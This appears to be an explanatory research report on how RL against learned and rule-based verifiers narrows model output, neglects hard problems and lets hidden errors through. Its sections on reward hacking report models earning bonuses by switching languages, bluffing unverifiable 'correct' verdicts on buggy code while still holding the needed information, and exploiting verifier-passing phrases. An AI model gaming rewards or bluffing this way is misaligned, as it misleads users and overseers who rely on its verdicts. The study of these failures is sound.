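A proof checker such as Lean can judge a proof without having seen anything like it, so it doesn't favour familiar proofs over strange but valid ones. Similarly, a test suite runs a program regardless of how odd the code looks.

Grading against an answer key accepts any derivation that ends in the right number, so training this way doesn't penalise strange methods and can reward new ones. It can seldom reward a new result, because somebody usually has to know the answer before writing the key.

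Even a learned verifier can score unfamiliar answers too high, because it has to give them some score. This is one way that empty text fools judge models. The premise needs evidence that learned verifiers tend to undervalue good unfamiliar answers in particular.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

One reason they might do so is that the people who rate the training data do. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the tendency to prefer conventional text typicality bias. They point to findings in psychology that people like things they have met before and tend to believe statements that are easy to read. In their model, the reward for an answer y is

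r(y) = u(y) + α × log a(y) + noise,

where u(y) is the answer's real usefulness and a(y) is its probability under the base model, which stands in for how typical it is. If α is positive, raters favour the more typical of two equally useful answers.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5.

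Some of this may be good judgement. Pairs of answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity, and a well-organised answer is both more helpful and easier to predict than a muddled one.

With this reward, the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

p(y) ∝ a(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β).

If two jokes are equally useful but the base model tells one ten times as often as the other, the odds between them start at ten to one. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the odds rise to about five million to one.

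But that figure is far too high, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For jokes of 50 tokens and β = 0.1, the corrected exponent is 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 50), or about 1.11, and the odds rise only to 13 to one. At β = 0.001, they would exceed a trillion to one. If the measured bias is accurate, it could collapse a policy trained with a tiny KL penalty but would have little effect under a strong one.

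Better reward models wouldn't remove the bias toward familiar answers, because they would correctly predict that people like them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, and that the problem persists as developers collect more preference data.

Many of the less typical answers remain available in the trained model. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers and a probability for each, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. When the task was to name a US state, direct requests kept producing California and Texas, while the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet stated were close to each state's frequency in a large training corpus. The method brings back variety the base model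 already had, so it doesn't show that the model can produce anything new.

### Scores where tastes differ

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how well verifiers' scores match people's ratings of answers to open-ended requests. They collected 15 answers to each of 50 prompts and 25 human ratings of each answer, then compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models, four judge models and 56 language models. The models' scores matched people's ratings substantially less well among answers that people rated about equally good, and among answers that divided the raters. They conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people value equally, so training favours one of them without good reason.

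Part of this fall is a statistical effect. When answers are nearly equal in quality, chance differences between ratings matter more, so even an excellent verifier would show a lower correlation. Controversial answers also aren't necessarily unfamiliar. An old joke, for example, can divide raters because it is crude. The study gives good reason to distrust small differences in reward on open-ended questions, but it doesn't show that reward models penalise new answers.

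The study is better known for its finding that models repeat themselves and one another. In 79% of cases, 50 answers from one model to one prompt had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too low a baseline. They found that answers to the same prompt typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The original study's same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

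It is unclear how much of this is a fault of the models. Schaeffer and colleagues examined metaphors about time in the original study's data, and 90% of them compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither team has a reliable measure of how often people would make it today.

### Judging research ideas

Research ideas are a more direct test, because a verifier for them should reward novelty. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extracted ideas from recent machine-learning papers and paired them. In some pairs, a conference had accepted one paper and rejected the other. In others, one paper had at least twice the citation rate of the other. A third set paired ideas written by people with ones written by language models, and two experts chose the better idea. The table shows how often verifiers picked the better idea by each standard, where guessing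 would be right 50% of the time.

| Verifier | Accepted or rejected | More or less cited | Human or model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight general reward models | 48–52% | 44–51% | 8–41% |
| Five judge models | 49–63% | 50–59% | 45–81% |
| IdeaReward, two versions | 67–68% | 70–72% | 98–100% |

General reward models did no better than guessing on the papers. They did worse on the third set, which Xin and colleagues attribute to a strong bias toward model-written text. These models are trained mostly on chatbot answers, so the bias fits the premise that learned verifiers give higher scores to what resembles their training data.

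IdeaReward, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, shows that suitable data can reduce the problem. Xin and colleagues trained it on 19,670 pairs of ideas, with the paper-based ones drawn from work older than the test papers. Its higher scores show that a learned verifier can judge ideas somewhat newer than its examples. The near-perfect results in the last column are weaker evidence, because its training included pairs of human- and model-written ideas, and it may have learned to recognise who wrote them. Reviewers and citing authors may also prefer familiar work, and if so, a verifier that predicts their choices well would also favour such work.

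### Whether judges grow more conventional

If training made a model favour predictable writing as a judge, developers who used it to train the next model could narrow that model further. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this effect in two families of 7-billion-parameter models. Before and after several stages of training, they had each family write short stories and judge the other family's stories.

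The trained models wrote more predictably, with 7% to 9% less surprise per token in one family and 24% to 25% less in the other, but their judgments barely changed. When they were asked which story was better, no model's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point, and growth of more than about 5 points is unlikely given the data. The test used only ten prompts and no dedicated reward models, but it is evidence against a strong feedback loop between writing and judging.

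Nik Khah and Bahreini did find a different fault. When asked which story was more creative, trained judges no longer reliably chose a story over the same words in random order. One chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. So a developer using a small judge model to reward creativity may get less sensible scores than one using it to reward quality.

### Whether probability follows the score

Mathematical arguments and experiments both support the premise that training moves probability toward answers that score highly. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. Patterns that the reward model favoured spread to most responses and to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score.

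Developers can offset this pull toward familiar answers by changing the reward. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for unfamiliar text. A small network predicts the language model's next internal state, and the bonus is larger when the prediction is poor. The bonus shrinks as the network learns, and the language model gets none for choosing its most likely token.

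The curiosity bonus rewards text that is new to the model during training, whether or not the verifier's data contains anything like it. In summaries by Gemma-2B, distinct n-gram diversity fell from 0.40 to 0.21 after ordinary RLHF, but only to 0.28 with the bonus, which did not lower the reward-model score. With the larger Gemma-7B, the bonus raised diversity only from 0.12 to 0.14.

### Rewarding quality and difference together

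*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that rewards an answer for differing from the others in its group. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that a trained classifier labels as different from it in meaning. Its reward is its quality score multiplied by its diversity.

For example, suppose five of eight jokes use the same pun and each scores 0.9 for quality, while a joke unlike any of the others scores 0.6. Ignoring a rescaling step, each of the five has a diversity of 3/7 and gets a reward of about 0.39, so the unique joke gets a higher reward. A unique joke with a quality score of zero gets no reward.

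Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. In the results below, "distinct answers" is the number of answers with different meanings on NoveltyBench, a test of variety. "Win rate" is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

| Model | Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Before | 5.28 | 31.9% |
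| Llama 8B | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Llama 8B | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 70B | Before | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 70B | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Llama 70B | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Besides using a diversity reward, DARLING differs from GRPO by omitting the division by the group's standard deviation. On the 8-billion-parameter model, that omission alone raised the win rate to 52.6% but the number of distinct answers to only 2.28. The diversity reward alone gave a win rate of 51.6% and 3.35 distinct answers. Most of the gain in variety therefore required both changes, while the omission alone produced more than half of the gain in quality.

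On competition mathematics, DARLING beat GRPO by 3.5 points at pass@1 and 7.6 at pass@128 with a 4-billion-parameter model, and by 1.9 and 10.2 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. But when Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, the policy often earned the bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, and the smaller model's pass@1 fell slightly below GRPO's.

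DARLING preserves variety among answers the verifier already scores highly. It compares each answer with others from the same policy, not with the verifier's training data. Because it multiplies quality by diversity, a good answer that the reward model scores near zero still gets almost no reward, however unusual it is. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses the same multiplication in part of its training, so it has the same limit there.

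A developer could try to reward novelty directly, but current judges are poor at recognising it. Xin and colleagues had four systems rate the novelty of 50 ideas from papers that were already public. The systems judged between 42% and 100% of the ideas to be novel. The worst system found the original paper for 80% of the ideas but still rated every one highly novel.

### New mathematics from familiar parts

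New answers can resemble the verifier's data. A result can be new to people even if experts would recognise every step, and an example from 2026 comes close to this.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He found a grid with slightly more than n such pairs, and conjectured that the maximum grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every fixed ε above zero. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε.

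Nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplify the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Erdős's grid uses ever larger pieces of a single number system, the complex numbers a + bi with whole-number a and b. The model's proof instead keeps the size bound fixed and moves through an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Mathematicians already knew how to build such sequences and had used them in coding theory and sphere packing. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious.

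The unusual part was the decision to pursue this route. Will Sawin explains that Erdős's method gives essentially the same bound in any fixed number system, so the calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of number systems. Most experts believed the conjecture, yet Shankar notes that the model spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample. A verifier familiar with existing mathematics might have recognised the steps without favouring the plan.

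The disproof shows that narrowing does not rule out novelty, but too little is public about the model's training to tell how it affected the chances of finding something new. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes the model behind the unit distance proof as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. To separate the effect of the verifier from the effect of greater skill, researchers would need to know which verifiers OpenAI used and how the model behaved before it was trained with them.

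The number of failed attempts matters too. Daniel Litt, another coauthor of the paper by Alon and colleagues, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Even a policy that rarely produces a new idea can make discoveries this way if someone can recognise the successes, which is much easier for proofs than for stories or research proposals.

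### Keeping variety outside the model

Search systems can preserve unusual ideas even when the model's own answers are narrow. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, stores a population of programs in a database and repeats four steps:

1. Choose some earlier programs from the database and put them in a prompt.
2. Have a language model propose changes to a program.
3. Run the new program and score it automatically.
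4. Add it to the database, which keeps both high-scoring and varied programs.

The database borrows from two methods in evolutionary computing. MAP-Elites sorts candidates into cells by their features and keeps the best in each cell. Island models let several populations develop separately and occasionally exchange members. If one cell holds short programs and another holds long ones, a short program that scores 70 can stay in the database even if a long one scores 90. Under GRPO, that short program would get a negative advantage in a group where most answers score 90.

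AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for such matrices, which dated from 1969.

Each stored program gives the model a different starting point that it doesn't have to reach by itself. Zhou and Li's puzzle-solving policy benefited similarly when they supplied openings it had stopped choosing. But the database can only hold ideas that the model proposes from some starting point. If the evaluator scores strange but promising programs below conventional ones in the same cell, the database, too, discards the strange ones.

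## Avoidance of hard questions and of claims that cannot be checked

Training against a verifier can leave a model weak on hard questions in three ways. The model may solve a problem so rarely that training has almost no correct answers to reinforce. It may learn to give a safe answer, such as "I don't know" or a claim nobody can test, when a real attempt could fail. Or developers may leave a kind of question out of training because they can't score the answers.

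Giving the safe answer is the only kind of avoidance that the model itself does. A model that learned little from hard problems, or whose developers never trained it to plan research, still attempts these tasks when asked, but does them less well than it might have.

### Problems the policy almost never solves

GRPO gets no signal from a group whose answers are all wrong. With groups of eight, the share of groups with at least one right answer is the policy's pass@8. The last column below shows the total advantage of a group's right answers, averaged over many groups, as a share of its value at a 50% success rate.

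| Success rate | Groups with a success | Average reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 45% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, it needs about 1,000 samples, or 125 groups of eight, for each success. A lone success gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group that size, but this only slightly offsets how rarely successes occur.

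Groups in which every answer is right provide no signal either, so GRPO learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty. The missing signal matters little on easy problems, where the policy has almost nothing left to learn, but it matters a lot on hard ones.

The neglect of hard problems can be temporary. Practice on moderately hard problems may build skills that harder ones need, and a problem whose success rate rises from 0.1% to 10% gets about 80 times as much reinforcement as before. A curriculum can speed this up, as the one with teacher-written solutions did when it extended the range of problems models could solve.

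### Self-training on the easy half

In self-training, the same imbalance appears in the training data. If a developer samples eight answers per problem and keeps the correct ones, a problem the model solves 50% of the time contributes four solutions on average, while one it solves 1% of the time contributes 0.08.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this imbalance in MetaMathQA, a set of new solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote to the problems in MATH, a competition dataset. People graded the problems from level 1 to level 5, and level 5 was the largest group. Yet 51.1% of the level-5 problems had no new solution, and the group accounted for only 10.5% of the new solutions.

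DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters, reached the right final answer at least once on 90% of a sample of MATH test problems when given somewhat more than 100 attempts at each. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since nobody checked the reasoning.

Tong and colleagues therefore generated more attempts at hard problems. For one dataset, they aimed for 40 correct solutions to every problem. For the other, they aimed for a number proportional to how often the model failed, up to 192 for the hardest problems. Llama3-8B's score on MATH rose from 21.2% to 46.6% after training on this kind of data. Almost any training on mathematics would have raised the score somewhat, so a comparison with about 590,000 solutions collected in the ordinary way is better evidence. The new datasets were about the same size and produced better models. Easy problems still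 mattered, and they made sure each one kept at least one generated solution.

*DART-Math* builds its data once, while *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) studies models that train repeatedly on their own output. Tail narrowing means that rare content, including solutions to hard problems, gradually disappears from that output.

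In tests on school mathematics, three of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse with only one or two samples per problem than after training on the original solutions alone. With more samples, the models improved most in the first round and stopped improving after the third. Their own solutions were shorter and more predictable than the originals, and fewer of them were for hard problems.

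To test whether the missing problems were responsible, Ding and colleagues added a reference solution for each problem the model had failed to solve. Performance improved regardless of the number of samples. This supports their explanation, but the added solutions gave the model outside knowledge as well as balancing the training data, and that knowledge could also explain the improvement.

When learning stalls on hard problems, one remedy is to give the model hints on the problems it fails. A hint can be the final answer, a reference solution, its first few steps, or a stronger model's comments on a failed attempt. This reportedly eases the stall and takes less compute than sampling hard problems over and over. But a model that has been shown the final answer can write reasoning that reaches it without justifying it, and a checker that looks only at the final answer will accept that reasoning.

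### Right answers that fail the check

Even when the policy solves a hard problem, the verifier may reject the solution. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to more than 4,400 problems without showing them an answer key. The judges rejected a larger share of correct answers on harder problems, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty.

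The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. Their own solutions were wrong more often on harder problems, and 39.1% of wrongful rejections on hard problems contained such a mistake. Using a more capable judge helped only a little. Accuracy on hard mathematics levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Suppose a policy solves a problem 2% of the time. With a perfect verifier, 15% of its groups of eight attempts contain a rewarded right answer. If the verifier rejects 40% of right answers, that falls to 9%. Zhou and colleagues tested judges on finished answers, not during training, so the size of this effect on a trained policy is unknown.

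A checker that has the answer key doesn't have to solve the problem, and when it rejects a right answer, the cause is often formatting. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) found that a checker requiring an exact match rejected 64.2% of Qwen3-8B's right answers to school mathematics problems in Japanese, compared with 12.2% in English. In 307 of the 308 wrongly rejected Japanese answers, the model had put the number in angle brackets.

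Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms and gave them to four checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Checkers often rejected an answer just because it ended with a full stop or a line break. Correct answers to hard problems could still be rejected more often than those to easy ones if they take more complicated forms. One checker rejected 37.5% of the equivalent answers written as sets, but Xin doesn't break the rejections down by difficulty.

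### When a safe answer pays more than an attempt

A policy can also learn to avoid attempts that would often succeed. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when this happens and tested the result on small language models.

In the main example, a model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must also give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. No set of tests can confirm that a function is correct, so rewarding the answer "correct" whenever the tests find no bug also rewards that answer for buggy functions whose bugs the tests miss.

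On such a program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. "Buggy" is an attempt that earns r with probability p, the chance that the failing input really works, so an attempt earns p × r on average. Suppose k of the n answers in a group are bluffs. If the advantage is simply the reward minus the group mean, the expected advantages are

bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b).

In every group that contains both, training favours attempts if pr/b is above 1 and bluffs if it is below 1.

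If p = 0.66 and r = 1, an attempt has an expected reward of 0.66. When a bluff's reward is 0.7, the ratio of the attempt's expected reward to the bluff's is 0.94. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, each bluff then has an expected advantage of +0.02 and each attempt −0.02. When a bluff's reward is 0.6, the ratio is 1.10, and each attempt in the same group has an expected advantage of +0.03. The policy is equally able in both cases, but training favors bluffs in the first and attempts in the second.

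The starting ratio doesn't determine the outcome of training. With b = 0.7, the policy keeps making some attempts for a while. If training raises their success rate above 70% before they become too rare, attempts start to earn more reward on average than bluffs and can become more common again.

### Bluffing against improvement

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules. Each puzzle asks whether a goal follows from them. To answer "underivable", the model must list everything that does follow, and it earns a reward r if the list is right. It earns b for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof, just as a model can call a program "correct" when that verdict can't be checked. The figures below show how often the model honestly answers "underivable" on underivable puzzles.

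The checker was compared with a random reward, given to each attempt with a probability equal to the policy's success rate before training. Both have the same expected reward at the start, but only the checker rewards better attempts more.

At a ratio of 0.80, the share of honest verdicts fell to almost zero with either reward. At 0.95, all four lottery runs collapsed, but all four runs with the checker recovered. Their share of honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48%, then rose to between 68% and 85%, while the success rate of attempts rose from 77% to about 86%. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse.

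The result was less clear on harder puzzles, which the model initially solved 66% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov chose a ratio of 0.92, close to the example with b = 0.7, and predicted beforehand that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering. None of the three runs recovered, but they ended with 20% to 47% honest verdicts, while all three lottery runs ended below 1%. This suggests that a checker can slow a collapse without preventing it when the ratio is just below the threshold.

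The collapsed models seem to have kept the information needed to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate the two. In ten collapsed models, the same probe still ranked a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. That makes "bluffing" a fairer description than "forgetting", although a probe can't show that the model uses the information when it answers.

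### Paying too little and paying too much

The coding experiments are harder to interpret because half of the programs are correct. Training soon makes the model answer "correct" more often on those programs, where that is the right answer. The same parameters produce the verdict on every program, so this also makes the model somewhat more likely to call faulty programs correct.

Bottman and Oblomkov estimate that on code the ratio must exceed about 2.1, not 1, for honest verdicts on faulty programs to rise from the start. At ratios between 1 and 2.1, honest verdicts should fall at first, then recover once the policy has settled on the correct programs.

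The table shows results for Phi-3.5-mini and a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which each have 3 to 4 billion parameters. "Faulty" is the share of faulty programs that the model called buggy, and "correct" is the share of correct programs it called correct.

| Ratio pr/b | Qwen, faulty | Qwen, correct | Phi, faulty | Phi, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
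| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At 1.25, the Qwen model called none of the faulty programs buggy by step 30, but the share it called buggy rose back to 39% by step 100. Phi's share also fell and recovered, and its figures in that row are from step 200.

At a ratio of 3, the reward for finding faults is so high that training also pushes the models to answer "buggy" for correct programs, and both mislabel about half of them. The test set has equal numbers of faulty and correct programs, so the average of the two columns is the overall accuracy. For the Qwen model, it was 73% before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. Even the best setting mostly prevented harm, and made the model only slightly better at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

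In another run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the Qwen model on faulty programs alone. Within 30 steps it called every program buggy, including the correct ones. Giving no reward for the answer "correct" would probably have much the same effect, because every answer about a correct program would get zero reward and those groups would provide no signal.

The reward a verifier gives to claims that nobody can check can change how often a policy makes them. If the reward is too generous, the policy makes such claims without good grounds, but with no reward it stops making them even when they are true.

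These experiments probably exaggerate the incentive to bluff on code. They rewarded "correct" without running any tests, so they treated every faulty program as one whose fault the tests would miss. A real test suite catches many faults, so bluffing would be rewarded less often.

### Saying "I don't know"

The same rule predicts when a policy will decline to answer. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three rewards leaves every advantage unchanged. Declining then pays b = λ, and a right answer pays r = 1 + λ. Setting pr/b to 1 gives the threshold

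λ = p / (1 − p).

The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the threshold was about 2.34. Before training, it declined 2% of the test problems.

| Penalty λ | Accuracy above which answering pays | Declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

With a penalty of 2.9, the model started below the accuracy it needed, but it passed 75% within 40 steps and kept answering. With a penalty of 9.4, it reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering, declining even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

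Ideally, a penalty would make a policy decline only the problems it is likely to get wrong. The model learned little of this selectivity, and the penalty affected how readily it answered across the whole test more than which problems it declined. At a penalty of 2.9, it declined 11% of the problems it had originally solved at most five times in eight, and 1% of the rest. At lower penalties, it answered most of the problems on which declining would have earned a higher reward.

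Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than declining to answer. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, but it has no chance if it says "I don't know." When they asked three popular language models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none gave the correct title or year.

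In Bottman and Oblomkov's terms, b is zero here, so an attempt with any chance of success has a higher expected reward than declining. Failed guesses don't make the policy more likely to decline, because they receive the same zero reward as "I don't know".

A zero penalty for wrong answers trains a model to guess, and a very high one can train it to decline every question. The engineer C. K. Chow described the same threshold rule for classifiers in 1970. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy's accuracy changes during training, so a penalty that is too harsh at the start may be reasonable later.

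Training only on problems that have answers can also make models guess more. Song and colleagues, cited by Bottman and Oblomkov, found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training set, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored the refusals.

### Starting generously

If a checker raises the success rate of attempts, a developer can reward attempts generously at first and reduce the reward later. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest waiting to reduce it until pr/b would be above 1 at the lower reward, with p measured on the partly trained model.

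On the harder logic puzzles, the model first trained with no reward for bluffing, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. It then trained with the reward that had given a ratio of 0.92 for the original model and now gave 1.07. In three runs, the share of honest verdicts never fell below 67%. It ended between 78% and 82%, compared with 20% to 47% in the runs that had used this reward from the start.

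The researchers repeated the schedule on the easier puzzles with a lottery in place of the checker in the generous phase, to test whether the checker was needed. The success rate stayed at about 76%, and honest verdicts dipped to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%. With the checker, honest verdicts never fell below 89%. The researchers ran each version only once.

Bottman and Oblomkov did not test the schedule on code, where it may be harder to use. A generous phase at a ratio of 3 would teach the model to judge correct programs to be wrong before the cut. A ratio of 2 avoids most of that harm but leaves a narrow target range, and the estimated limits may differ for another model.

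A developer can't apply the threshold unchanged to ordinary GRPO, because these experiments left out the division by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that including it would move the threshold for one of their models from pr = b to r = b. With p = 0.77, that model could then tolerate a ratio as low as 0.77. Most of the limits they measured also come from one or two runs of models with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

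### Work without a verifier

Many important questions never enter this kind of training. Whether a research direction was a good choice may take years to become clear, and experts may still disagree about it afterwards. RLVR can't use such questions, and the earlier results on research ideas show how badly a general reward model can judge answers to them. If developers put most of their effort into tasks they can check, other skills should improve more slowly.

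The research group Epoch AI found some evidence for this in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately targeted both fields, and software can check the answers. Progress on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, did not speed up in the same way, perhaps because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on its kind of task. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models arrived, too little to detect a change reliably.

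METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested public models on both kinds of task. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. But most of the overall improvement could come from better coding, so the finding doesn't settle whether judgement is improving too.

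The models still do worse where the work takes judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results describe the models' current ability and don't show how fast they are improving. For example, a count of zero useful designs can't show whether the latest attempts came closer than earlier ones.

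This evidence does not show that the choice of training tasks caused the gap. Designing a useful test may be harder than most programming tasks, or may depend on knowledge that METR's staff never wrote down. If models improve on hard-to-score tasks, that could be because skills learned on checkable problems carry over, because developers used judge models to train on tasks that are harder to check, or because larger models are better at everything.

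Comparing public models can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in much more than their training tasks. A developer could train two copies of one base model with the same amount of computing power, one only on checkable tasks and the other on a mix of checkable and uncheckable tasks. Graders who don't know which copy wrote which answer could then score both on research plans or policy advice. If the copy trained only on checkable tasks improved less than the other, the choice of tasks would be at least part of the cause. If it got worse than the base model, training only on checkable tasks would have harmed its performance on other kinds of work.

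The graders could also count the claims in each answer that are hard to verify. A policy trained with a judge model might keep answering open-ended questions but leave out its most useful speculations, and a score for the whole answer might not reflect the change. The coding experiments suggest that hard-to-verify claims could become rarer or more common, depending on what the judge rewards.

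## Hidden errors: wrong answers the verifier accepts

A hidden error is a wrong answer that the verifier confidently accepts. Training makes the model more likely to give such answers, and they raise the average reward just as right answers do, so developers who watch only that average will miss them.

Hidden errors have three sources. The base model may already give some wrong answers that pass, and training then keeps them. The policy may also start to produce a feature that makes wrong answers pass, and training then makes that feature more common. Lastly, a correct answer can come from wrong reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so grading by the answer key rewards the method. But the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the answer is 1/2.

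### When right answers are rare

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. If a policy gives 10,000 answers and 10% are right, the verifier accepts 900 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. On a harder question, only 0.1% of the answers might be right. The verifier then accepts 9 of the 10 right answers and about 100 of the 9,990 wrong ones, so 92% of the accepted answers are wrong.

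A developer who trains on these accepted answers is mostly teaching the policy to make mistakes. Even so, the share of right answers has risen from 0.1% to about 8%. Whether it keeps rising depends on why the verifier accepted the wrong answers.

The table shows three rounds of self-training, assuming each new policy gives answers in the same proportions as the previous round's accepted answers. In the first row, every wrong answer has an independent 1% chance of passing each time it is checked. In the second row, 1% of the original wrong answers contain a phrase that always makes them pass.

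| Share of right answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers pass by chance | 0.1% | 8.3% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Wrong answers pass because of a phrase | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.8% |

The verifier starts with the same error rates in both rows. When the errors are random, a wrong answer that passed once is no more likely to pass again than any other wrong answer, so filtering soon removes it. When the errors depend on a phrase, the first round trains the policy to give wrong answers that the verifier will never reject.

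### How much random error training tolerates

Random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction, as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi explain this with the quantity

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

J is the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. In the example above, it is 0.89. Only this difference affects learning, because GRPO compares each answer with its group and a reward that all answers receive equally has no effect. In theory, learning slows as J shrinks, stops when J is zero, and reverses when J is negative.

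Experiments partly support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the verdicts on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was still 0.4. In another study, flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3 to 5 points. Slower learning can also lower the final score when the training budget is fixed.

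Systematic errors don't always spread. Another team trained a model on programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points but did not affect accuracy on new problems, and the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps. An error can spread only if the policy triggers it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

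### Arithmetic with planted errors

To study this directly, Egashira and colleagues planted known errors in an exact verifier for adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four answers to each. They also scored every answer with the original verifier in the background to measure how often the models were actually correct.

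The table shows pass@1 on 500 new problems.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accept half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Reject half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
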